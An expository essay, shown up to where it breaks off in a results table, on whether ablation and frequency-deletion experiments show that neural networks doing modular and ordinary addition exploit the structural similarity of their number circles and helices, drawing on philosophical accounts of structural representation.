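# Do ablation and frequency interventions show that arithmetic networks exploit structural similarity?

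## How networks add numbers with circles and helices

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In general, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus. Small neural networks that learn this task from examples often store the numbers as points on circles. Several language models do something similar for ordinary addition. Their internal states for the numbers from 0 to 99 lie close to a helix, which combines circles with a straight line.

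Relations among the points on such a circle mirror relations among the numbers. This mirroring is called structural similarity, and one tradition in the philosophy of cognitive science holds that it can make an inner state represent something, much as a map's layout makes it a map of a particular town. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) adds the causal condition that the system's success must depend on the similarity. Experiments that delete or alter the circles seem the obvious way to test for this dependence. To judge those experiments, we need some idea of what the circles are and how a network could add with them.

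### The parts of a network that adds

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and training adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in tokens, which are units of text such as a word or a number. It first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, using a table called the embedding.

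Each position in the input then carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every later layer adds its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) likens the stream to an addressable memory. Attention layers move information between positions, so in "3 + 4 =" the position of the equals sign can receive information about the 3 and the 4. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's values at that position and passes it through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

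Researchers measure a network's performance by its accuracy and its loss. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the right answer has the highest logit. Loss, usually cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logits imply for the right answer, averaged over problems. An intervention can raise the loss without changing accuracy. For example, a network that gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 and one that gives every right answer 0.6 both have perfect accuracy, but their losses are about 0.01 and 0.51. For comparison, spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

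A network learning modular addition trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. Often it soon gets all the training sums right but still fails on the test sums, which means it has memorised the training sums. Test accuracy rises sharply only much later, and this late generalisation is called grokking. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it with a tiny network that adds modulo 67. The network's weights look like noise at first but become periodic as test accuracy improves. By the end, each neuron's weights rise and fall several times as the input number runs from 0 to 66. Grokking depends on training settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With too little weight decay the network only memorises, and with too much it learns nothing.

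### Addition as rotation

The periodic weights are easier to understand if we place the numbers on a circle. For a modulus P and a whole-number frequency k, the number a goes at angle 2πka/P. Its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. Counting from 0 to P goes around the circle once when k = 1 and twice when k = 2, because each step is then twice as long.

Adding b to a now means turning from a's point through b's angle. The wrap-around comes free, since a full turn ends where it began. A network has no protractor, though; it has the coordinates of two points and needs the coordinates of a third. School trigonometry supplies them:

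cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

What remains is the readout, the later part of the network that turns this point into an answer. For every candidate c it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so an output layer can compute the score as a weighted sum of two quantities the network already has. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) worked out this procedure from the weights of a trained transformer, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) named it Clock.

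In the example 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, the numbers 0 to 4 sit at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The angles for 3 and 4 add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The point for 3 is (−0.809, −0.588) and the point for 4 is (0.309, −0.951). The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. The result, (−0.809, 0.588), is also the point at 144 degrees. The scores for the five candidates follow, for this circle and for a second one with k = 2.

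| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Either circle alone picks out 2, but the two together give a much wider margin, because a wrong candidate that scores nearly as high on one circle scores much lower on the other. The wider margin is especially important when the modulus is large. When P is 113, the best wrong candidate on any single circle scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. Several circles of different frequencies reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 analysis of two-layer networks, describes the outcome as a majority vote among frequencies.

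Real networks seem to do the middle of this calculation differently. The identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and a layer that only forms weighted sums and cuts off negative values is poorly suited to multiplying. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks average the two points instead, a method they named Pizza. The average of the points for 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, halfway between 216 and 288. Twice 252 is 504, which again comes to 144 degrees and the answer 2. The average moves towards the centre of the circle as the two points move apart, and when they are exactly opposite each other it lies at the centre and has no direction. The score therefore gains a factor and becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). Angle-doubling also appears in the work of Pearce and colleagues, who gave a small network a ready-made circular embedding. It solved addition modulo 67 with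 five neurons, and its output weights went round the circle twice as fast as its input weights.

Researchers dispute how many networks follow the Clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. If the network multiplied as the trigonometric identities require, its first-layer activations at one frequency should have traced a ring. Instead, they filled a disc, as sums of two points on a circle do. After a statistical comparison across hundreds of circuits, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock's middle step is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. The Clock is therefore best taken as an idealisation. Both accounts include a circular embedding and a final score that peaks at a + b, but the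 computation between them is less tidy than the identities suggest.

### The number helix

Language models face a different task, since 17 + 25 is 42 and nothing wraps round. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found periodic structure in three mid-sized language models, and they describe a model's state for the number a with the formula

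helix(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

B(a) has nine entries: the number itself, which gives a straight line, and two coordinates for each of four circles. The matrix C maps these nine numbers to the much longer residual stream vector. One circle combined with a line makes an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Four circles sharing the line extend the helix to more dimensions than we can draw.

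A circle of period T places a at 360 · a/T degrees, so it records the remainder of a on division by T. For 17 and 25 the angles, in degrees, are these:

| Period | 17 | 25 | 17 + 25 = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 5 | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| 10 | 252 | 180 | 72 |
| 100 | 61.2 | 90 | 151.2 |

In every row, the first two angles add up to the third once full turns are removed. The period-2 circle has only two points in use, one for even numbers and the opposite one for odd. The period-10 circle represents the units digit, so 17, 27 and 37 all sit at seven tenths of a turn. Of the four circles, only the one with period 100 places 17 and 27 at different points. The line also separates them.

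The choice of periods follows decimal notation and is partly a modelling decision. Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. They chose 100 because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the language model Llama, also finds circles with periods 20 and 50. The number helix is therefore a compact approximation to the model's number states and may not capture everything in them.

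### Structural similarity and why it is cheap

Relations among points on these circles match relations among numbers. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, calls such a match a structural correspondence and gives the standard definition. It involves vehicles, the internal states that do the representing, with a relation V among them, and a target, the things represented, with a relation H among them. The two structures correspond if some function f maps vehicles to target things so that V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they map to. For a map of Europe, the vehicles are dots, V might be "less than a centimetre apart", and H would be "less than the corresponding distance apart" for cities. The match can be partial, with some relations preserved and others lost, which is why Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat similarity as a matter of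 degree.

The definition doesn't specify which relation must be preserved, and a circle of numbers has at least two that matter. The first is nearness. On the k = 1 circle for modulus 5, two points lie 72 degrees apart exactly when their numbers are neighbours (counting 4 and 0 as neighbours). The second is addition, which relates three numbers. The angles of two points add up to the angle of a third exactly when the numbers of the first two add up to the number of the third.

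An arrangement of numbers on a circle can easily preserve either nearness or addition without the other. On the k = 2 circle, the numbers run 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, so 0 sits between 3 and 2, and 1 is nearly opposite it. Nearby points no longer represent nearby numbers, yet addition works as well as before. Rotating the k = 1 circle by 30 degrees keeps every distance between points the same, so it preserves nearness. But 1 is now at 102 degrees and 2 at 174, which sum to 276, while 3 is at 246, so adding angles no longer matches adding numbers. A plot showing numbers in order around a ring is therefore evidence that nearness is preserved, but a network may add without using nearness.

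Addition still holds on the turned circle if we read the relation as "add the angles, then subtract 30 degrees". But if we can redefine the relation freely, we can make almost any set of objects with enough members match addition. For example, we could label five coins from different countries 0 to 4 and say that two coins "yield" a third whenever their labels add up to its label modulo 5. The coins would match modular addition perfectly, but only because we copied the definition of "yield" from it. We could do the same with a network that has merely memorised the 25 sums modulo 5 and stores each number as an arbitrary vector. Philosophers therefore object that structural similarity is too easy to find. As Artiga notes, structure-preserving mappings are common even among things that represent nothing, so the existence of one isn't enough to make something a representation. *Can structural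 correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 paper that applies the idea to language models, reports that theorists disagree about what else is needed, but that many require the system to be able to exploit the match.

An obvious first fix is to count only relations that are physically or geometrically real, such as the angle between two vectors. This rules out the coins and gives some reason to count the circles, since arbitrary vectors do not form a ring by accident. But it does not show that the network uses the ring. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information.

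Periodic structure can occur without the matching ability. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of all of the many language models they examined, and in older word embeddings. The same components appear in how often numbers occur in text, with no network involved. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads its input one step at a time) on the same text, and tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's embeddings scored 85. The LSTM's scored at chance, although their period-10 component was larger. The average positions of the ten last-digit groups differed in the LSTM, but the numbers within each group scattered so widely that the groups overlapped.

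Networks trained on modular addition can contain periodic structure without adding well. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a 2026 study of small MLP networks, trained some of them on data with so many wrong answers that they could not generalise, and their accuracy was 0.40 per cent. Their weights still contained waves whose phases had nearly the right additive relation, and idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8 per cent. Pearce and colleagues report a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while keeping its periodic embedding. They also point to networks that solve the task with less circular representations. Finding a circle in a network that adds well is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it, though these cases don't show that it goes unused.

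Interventions seem to offer stronger evidence than inspecting activations. Performance fell sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed the circles' frequencies from their small transformer, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from a language model. But these results leave open whether the networks succeed because the circle or helix matches the structure of arithmetic. Erasing the arbitrary vectors of a network that had memorised its sums would also ruin its answers, even though the relations among those vectors never mattered.

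## What it takes for similarity to be causally relevant

A driver with an accurate map of a city is more likely to arrive than a driver with a bad one, and it is natural to say that the first driver arrives because the map resembles the city. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat this as a literal causal claim and extend it to internal states that nobody reads. On their account, a system exploits a structural similarity when its success causally depends on that similarity. This would distinguish a network that adds using its number circle from one that has memorised its sums, provided we can say what the causal dependence consists in.

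### Similarity and success as variables

They take their notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward, whose interventionism treats causal claims as claims about what would happen if something were different. In the version they use, a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X, and no other variable, would also change Y. A falling barometer needle precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not bring on a storm, so the needle does not cause it.

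A change to X counts as an intervention only if any effect it has on Y goes through X and it is not correlated with other causes of Y. A trial of a fever drug breaks the first rule if the pills also contain aspirin, and the second if doctors give the drug only to patients who are already recovering.

For representations, X is the degree of structural similarity between the vehicle and its target, and Y is the degree to which a mechanism succeeds. A mechanism is an organised set of parts that together produce a capacity, such as navigating or adding. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept any respectable measure of success, including how often the system reaches a given level of performance, or how likely it is to do so. For a network that adds, accuracy and loss both qualify.

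Woodward's condition is easy to meet, since it is enough that one change to X changes Y in one setting. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that raising the similarity raises success and that lowering it lowers success. The relation must be systematic, so that we can tell which values of X go with which values of Y, and stable, so that it holds across a wide range of background conditions.

They do allow that success may level off, or even fall, once similarity passes a certain point. Good maps leave out most of the terrain, because a map with every detail would be too cumbersome to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely makes worse predictions. This limit is reasonable, but it lets a defender of the theory easily explain away any flat result. An experiment therefore tests the theory only if the researchers say beforehand over what range they expect success to increase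 with similarity.

*Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin, 2024) distinguishes two ways similarity can get worse. One part of the vehicle may correspond to several parts of the target, as when a single dot marks both Paris and Rome. Or the parts may stand in the wrong relation, as on a map that puts Rome north of Paris. On a number circle, moving the point for 3 onto the point for 4 would make one point correspond to both numbers, while swapping the two points would put them in the wrong relation.

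Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the distances in the rat's surroundings. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it knows and distorting this pattern to a chosen degree. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should find food less often, in proportion to the distortion. The distortion should also affect the rat's success only by lowering the similarity. If it also made the rat drowsy, the drowsiness could explain why the rat found food less often.

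Proportion is a demanding standard, and whether a system appears to meet it depends partly on how we measure success. Several number circles provide a wide margin, so a slight distortion could leave accuracy at 100 per cent and a further one might then reduce it abruptly, whereas loss would reflect both distortions.

### The objection that the vehicle does all the work

An experimenter can change a similarity only by changing the vehicle or the target, and in practice nearly always changes the vehicle. It might therefore seem simpler to say that the structure of the rat's map causes the rat's success and to leave similarity out of the explanation.

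Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what a system does with how well it does. Changing the map changes where the rat goes. Whether the rat then finds food depends on the maze as well, and if someone rebuilds the maze to fit the new map, the rat will take a new route and still eat. Suppose that a rat finds food on 90 per cent of trials when its map matches the maze and on 30 per cent when it does not:

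| | Success in maze A | Success in maze B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of maze A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Map of maze B | 30% | 90% | 60% |

We learn nothing about the rat's average success from knowing only its map or only the maze, but we learn a great deal from knowing whether the two match. This is why Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that the vehicle's structure alone has no systematic or stable relation to success, whereas similarity has a systematic and stable one.

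The reply works well for rats, which encounter many mazes. It is harder to apply to arithmetic, because 1 + 1 is 2 modulo 5 in every environment. A network trained on that task covers only one column of the table, and within that column the vehicle's structure predicts success as well as the similarity does. To fill in the other column, an experimenter would have to change the task, for instance by changing which answers count as correct.

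Even that would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose an idealised network adds modulo 5 by adding angles, with 1 at 72 degrees and 2 at 144. If we swap those two points at the input and leave the readout alone, 1 + 1 gives 144 + 144 = 288 degrees, which the readout turns into 4. Only 11 of the 25 possible sums come out right. But if users also swap the symbols 1 and 2 when they type, all 25 come out right again. The altered network's success has therefore changed without any further change to the network, as the reply predicts.

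The same exchange can be made in a network that has memorised the 25 sums and stores each number as an arbitrary vector. Exchanging the vectors for 1 and 2 leaves the same 11 sums right, and exchanging the symbols restores all 25. Scrambling more of the vectors would generally do more damage, so success also falls by degrees. But success in this network depends only on each vector standing for the right number. The distinction between action and success therefore establishes that success depends on some match between vehicle and target, but not that the match is structural.

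### Detectors and the reordered thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski come closer to filling this gap in discussing detectors. A detector is an internal state that is useful because it responds to one condition, regardless of how it relates to the system's other states. Their example is a thermostat in which a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes and switches the furnace on or off. The strip's shapes mirror the temperatures. For instance, its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C.

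They ask us to imagine a thermostat with an odd strip whose shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. If each shape still occurs at its own temperature and still puts the furnace into the right state for that temperature, the thermostat works as well as ever. So although an ordinary strip's series of shapes does resemble the series of temperatures, that resemblance plays no part in the thermostat's success. In contrast, moving the dots on a map while keeping their labels makes the map useless for finding a route.

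Artiga describes a detector, such as a light-sensitive cell in the eye, with a list of its firing rates, the light intensity that causes each one, and the effect each one has downstream. The list is enough to explain how the cell does its job, and it includes no relations between firing rates. We could therefore change those relations and the cell would still do its job, so long as each line of the list stayed the same.

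The memorising network can also be written as a list with one line for each pair of numbers, but the angle-adding network cannot, at least not without losing what is distinctive about it. If 1 and 2 swap places on its circle, 1 + 1 and 0 + 4 both land at 288 degrees, although the answers should be 2 and 4. Relabelling the answers cannot help, because one point would need two labels. Of the 120 ways to place five numbers on five evenly spaced points, only 20 allow the network to add by adding angles, even if we relabel the answers freely. The order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 is one of the 20. For the other 100, someone would have to move the points back before the angles are added, or replace the adding with a list. In the angle-adding network, the relations among the states therefore do something that the states could not do individually.

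The rat brain contains a map that mirrors the layout of the body surface, but this layout seems to make little difference to behaviour. *Neural Representations Unobserved* discusses an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) connected a ring of infrared sensors to the part of the brain containing this map. Some connections respected the map's layout, and others scrambled it. All the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart, though those with an orderly layout learned faster. Facchin concludes that the map's spatial layout does not guide the rats' behaviour. The evidence is less clear than in the thermostat example, because the rewiring also changed which sensor fed which neuron and because the rats had time to learn. An artificial network could likewise recover if it went on training after someone had rearranged its circle, and its recovery would not show that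 the original arrangement had played no causal role.

### Control from inside the system

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish structural representations from detectors by what drives the process. They compare two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and follows satellite navigation. The city controls the first person's walk. Much of the control over the second person's walk lies in the navigation system, whose instructions depend on its stored map as well as on the streets.

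A process with this kind of internal control can also run off-line, when the thing represented is absent. Someone can plan next year's trip on a digital map, and a rat's place cells can fire in the order of a possible route while the animal sleeps. In such cases, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require that the mechanism transform the vehicle through an internally controlled process and use the result. The result's usefulness must also depend on how well the process resembles what would happen in the target. They stress that internal control is not enough, since a system could be controlled internally without exploiting any similarity.

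It is unclear what this would require of a network that adds. Many of these networks are feedforward, meaning that signals pass only once from input to output. Activity starts when a and b arrive and stops when the network produces the answer. Such a network cannot rehearse a sum in advance, so it lacks internal control if that means activity that continues without input.

A looser reading is too permissive. The network receives a and b but must construct a + b, which is not in the input. Numbers are also abstract and have no causal influence on the network, so no state that represents a sum is causally controlled by its target. But a memorised table also produces a sum that was not in the input. Moreover, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that a detector may be only indirectly connected to what it detects. For example, some bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north, which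 leads them to oxygen-free water because it happens to lie in that direction. A state that correlates with a + b because a and b jointly cause it could be an indirect detector of this kind.

The most useful reading lies between these and comes from their conditions on off-line use. The network's own set-up should determine how it gets from the points for a and b to the point for a + b, this step should mirror addition, and faults in the mirroring should lead to faults in the answers. Correct answers to sums that were absent from training are some evidence of such a process, because a memorised list has no entry for those sums, but we cannot tell from them which internal structure is responsible. For a feedforward network, then, the demand for internal control is largely the demand for exploited similarity, applied to an operation as well as to an arrangement of states. Artiga points out that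 detectors can work off-line too, as a body clock does when it keeps time for days without daylight, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the demand for internal control.

### Sensitivity to relations and relevance to success

As Artiga reports it, Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) holds that a system exploits a structural correspondence only if some component is causally sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and this sensitivity helps to explain how the system performs its task. For example, suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their hues happen to mirror something in the environment. The match is useless to the animal because no process in the brain responds to differences in hue.

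In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams builds on Shea's account and splits exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system has causal sensitivity if its later processing changes when the relations among its internal states change. It has success relevance if it does better or worse depending on how well those relations match the target. A system can have causal sensitivity without success relevance. For example, the distances among states in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the distances among the brain states affect what the frog does, the asteroids do not help explain how it catches flies.

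Williams illustrates causal sensitivity with work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They found a vector that tended to change a language model's output to a country's capital when they added it to the model's internal state for that country. The same vector led from China to Beijing and from Somalia to Mogadishu, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This suggests that the model's processing responds to a relation between two states, their offset, as well as to each state alone. It doesn't yet show that success depends on how well the offsets match geography.

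Chen and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Williams also discusses, came closer to showing success relevance. They used the internal states of two language models to estimate the latitude and longitude at which each model placed a city. Then they changed the states to move this estimate towards or away from the city's true position, and asked the model which country the city was in. Moving the estimate away made the answers much worse, and moving it closer made them slightly better. Chen and colleagues suspected that the models were already close to the best they could do, which would fit Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's point about a limited range. The experiment is a good example for work on arithmetic to follow, because it changed the degree of fit in both directions instead of deleting the structure.

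Williams has two reservations about it, and both apply to numbers too. The first is about what counts as success, which Shea ties to the processes that made a behaviour persist, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. For an artificial network, the natural candidate is training. A small network trained on modular addition received feedback on correct sums, so it succeeds when it gives correct sums. A language model trained only to predict text succeeds, on this view, when it gives probable continuations, whether or not they are true. After "17 + 25 =" the probable continuation and the true one are nearly always the same, but they could differ for long sums that people often get wrong, or in a careless pupil's homework. Later training that rewards correct answers would make truth the standard.

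The other reservation is that Chen and colleagues tested only one correspondence. The internal states might match how names of cities and countries occur together in text, and match real geography only as a by-product. Williams proposes adjusting the fit to each rival structure separately and comparing the effects on success. That comparison works only where the rivals differ. The helix's period-10 circle groups numbers by their remainder on division by 10, which is the same as grouping numerals by their last digit. No adjustment of the circle could improve the fit to one grouping and worsen the fit to the other. An experiment might therefore show that a language model exploits the grouping but leave open whether the model is grouping numbers or numerals.

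### Objections to structural representation

Alex Morgan (2014) raised the objection that led Gładziejewski and Miłkowski to the reordered thermostat. In an ordinary thermostat, the shapes of the strip map onto temperatures in a way that preserves their order, and the device could hardly work without some mapping between the two. So thermostats seem to exploit structural similarity, and detectors therefore seem to be structural representations. Nirshberg and Shapiro likewise argue that the two differ only in degree. A thermometer marked at every degree has a rich structure, one marked at every tenth degree has less, and one with a single mark at freezing point shows only whether the temperature is above or below freezing. There is no obvious point in this series at which the thermometer stops being a structural representation and becomes a detector.

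The reordering test gives a partial answer, because it depends on whether anything in the device responds to the relations among its states, not on how many states there are. Artiga applies the test to a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell normally fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The relation between the two states has changed, but the cricket escapes as often as before, as long as each state still corresponds to the presence or absence of a bat.

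A critic can correctly point out that a reordered strip still mirrors temperature, though under a less obvious relation among its shapes. This freedom to choose the relation makes structural similarity easy to find. Shea's condition removes most of this freedom, since a relation counts only if some later process responds to it. If the furnace switch responds to each shape separately, no relation among the shapes counts, obvious or not. Only the critics' claim about degree remains, and it seems right. A real network might rely on its circle for most sums and on memorised exceptions for the rest. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's criterion can accommodate such a mixture because they treat both similarity and success as matters of degree.

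Artiga thinks that the two camps have partly been talking past each other, because "using a structural correspondence" can mean several things. He sets out a series of definitions, each of which keeps the earlier conditions and adds one more:

| Condition added | Example that meets the definition |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
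| The system also uses the relations among the states | A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that, on one hypothesis, fire in step to mark two features as belonging to one object |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a remembered view with its present view to find food |
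| The system can operate off-line | A rat that plans a route with its place cells |

Morgan's objection works against the definition in the top row but not against those below it. A network that really adds angles would satisfy the definition in the third row, because whatever combines the two points responds to how they are placed. It is doubtful that the network satisfies the fourth, since it performs few kinds of operation, and a feedforward network has no off-line use. Artiga also observes that philosophers have often credited neural networks with structural representations without showing, as they would need to, that a network performs worse when the correspondence between relations weakens and all other correspondences stay the same.

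Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, finds a different ambiguity. Some philosophers use "structural representation" for a single map-like object, others for the whole range of states that a measuring device can take, and others for the way an indicator's states follow its target through time. Facchin once argued that indicators are structural representations in the map-like sense, but now withdraws the claim because no single state of an indicator resembles its target in structure. The term also applies to a computation whose steps mirror changes in something else. For example, a shop's computer subtracts the goods sold from the goods in stock, so its count changes as the stock on the shelves does.

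A network that adds fits this last sense best, in which a computation mirrors its target through its steps. The states themselves can then be arbitrary, so a short string of digits may stand for a larger quantity than a long one does. Even a memorised table of sums mirrors addition perfectly, since it always goes from the states for a and b to the state for a + b. Similarity in this sense is hardly different from getting the sums right, so it can't explain why the network gets them right. Experiments on number circles therefore need a narrower relation, such as the angles between internal states, which we can measure without looking at the answers.

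*Neural Representations Unobserved* raises a doubt about whether a number circle is a vehicle at all. The dots on a paper map all exist at once, but a group of neurons can be in only one state at a time, so the space of its possible states is an abstraction rather than a working part of a mechanism. The same seems to hold of a network that is adding 3 and 4, since it has no active state for 0, 1 or 2 at that moment. For a small network, a fair answer is that its embedding table stores the vectors for all the numbers together, and an experimenter can rearrange them there. The helix deeper inside a language model has no such table behind it, and an experimenter changes the state for one number at a time, which makes it harder to call the helix a single map. This matters less to the causal question, because the states for a and b are both present during a single sum, and later processing may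 or may not depend on how they are related.

In his last and deepest objection, Artiga finds it plausible that structural correspondences are causally relevant to success but doubts that this is what makes something a representation. Even simple detectors rely on a correspondence in a loose sense, yet few people regard them as clear cases of representation. Clear cases, such as the rat's map, also have other features, including off-line use, and those features may be what makes them representations. Artiga admits that this argument is an inference to the best explanation and could be mistaken. If it is right, experiments could still show whether a network exploits the similarity between its circle and arithmetic, but that would not settle whether the circle represents numbers.

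### What an experiment has to show

To establish that a network exploits the structure of its number circle or helix, an experiment has to show four things.

1. The intervention changed the degree of similarity. Researchers need to measure the fit between internal relations and arithmetic from the internal states themselves, because a measure based on the answers would make similarity and success the same variable.
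2. It changed nothing else that affects success. A useful comparison is a change of equal size that leaves the relevant relations intact.
3. Success followed similarity by degrees, in the expected direction and over a range fixed in advance. The measure of success must suit the network's training and be fine enough to register small losses.
4. The match with arithmetic mattered, and not the vehicle alone. Rearrangements that preserve addition should do little harm while others of the same size do a lot, or a new task that fits the altered structure should restore success. In either case, the result must be one that a memorised list would not also produce.

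## Removing frequencies from networks trained on modular addition

Later work on the circles builds on a method that Nanda and colleagues introduced. They broke a trained network's behaviour down into waves of different frequencies, deleted some of them and measured the change in loss. Deleting a few particular waves ruined the network's performance, while deleting all the others did no harm. What this implies about whether the network exploits structural similarity depends on where in the network they made each deletion and on which other ways of adding would have given the same losses.

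### The network and its key frequencies

The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it added modulo 113. It took the three tokens "a b =" as input and gave its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,830. The network grokked, and its accuracy on the remaining sums approached 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

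Any list of 113 values, one for each number from 0 to 112, is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 different frequencies. The Fourier transform finds the size of each wave. Only six frequencies had an appreciable size in the trained embedding. Five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also played a large part in the later layers, and Nanda and colleagues called these the key frequencies. The rest of the network made little use of the sixth, even though its circle was plainly visible in the embedding.

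Which frequencies a network learns depends on its random starting weights. Four more networks that differed only in those weights each learned three or four key frequencies, and the sets differed.

### Deleting waves from the output

The most quoted experiment alters the logits, the network's scores for each candidate answer c. For each c, the logits on all 12,769 sums form a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves in a and b, such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues set chosen waves to zero, converted the result back into logits and computed the loss.

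Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss markedly, and deleting any of the others did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The four other networks behaved in the same way. Without their key frequencies, their losses rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing gives.

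The 70 per cent improvement in loss is tiny in absolute terms. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, so the improvement appears only in the seventh decimal place. It is good evidence that the deleted waves contributed nothing useful, but hardly evidence that the network became better at adding.

The larger limitation is that the experiment edits the logits, which are the network's final output. No later layer receives the altered scores, so the experiment cannot show causal sensitivity. The edit also couldn't happen inside the network on a single sum, because a wave is a pattern across sums. The filtered score for 3 + 4 depends on the scores that the network computed for thousands of other sums.

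### Replacing neurons and deleting directions

In two other experiments, Nanda and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the MLP neurons. They approximated 433 of the 512 neurons with a short formula containing the sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, and products of two of these. The formula accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in each of these neurons' activations. They then replaced the real activations with the formula's values and left the other 79 neurons unchanged. The loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. In a stricter version, they kept only the parts of each neuron's activation that varied as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at a key frequency, and the loss fell by 77 per cent.

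These replacements show that the formulas capture the part of the neurons' output that matters. They do not test the circles in the embedding, because the experimenter computes the replacement values directly from a and b. The 433 neurons would have received the same values whatever the embedding contained.

The other experiment concerns the weights from the neurons to the logits. These weights act almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' total size. Along each of the ten directions, the activations varied as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), with a fit of between 93 and 98 per cent. Keeping only the activity along these directions halved the loss. Removing it and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, again worse than uniform guessing.

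| Where the edit acts | Edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
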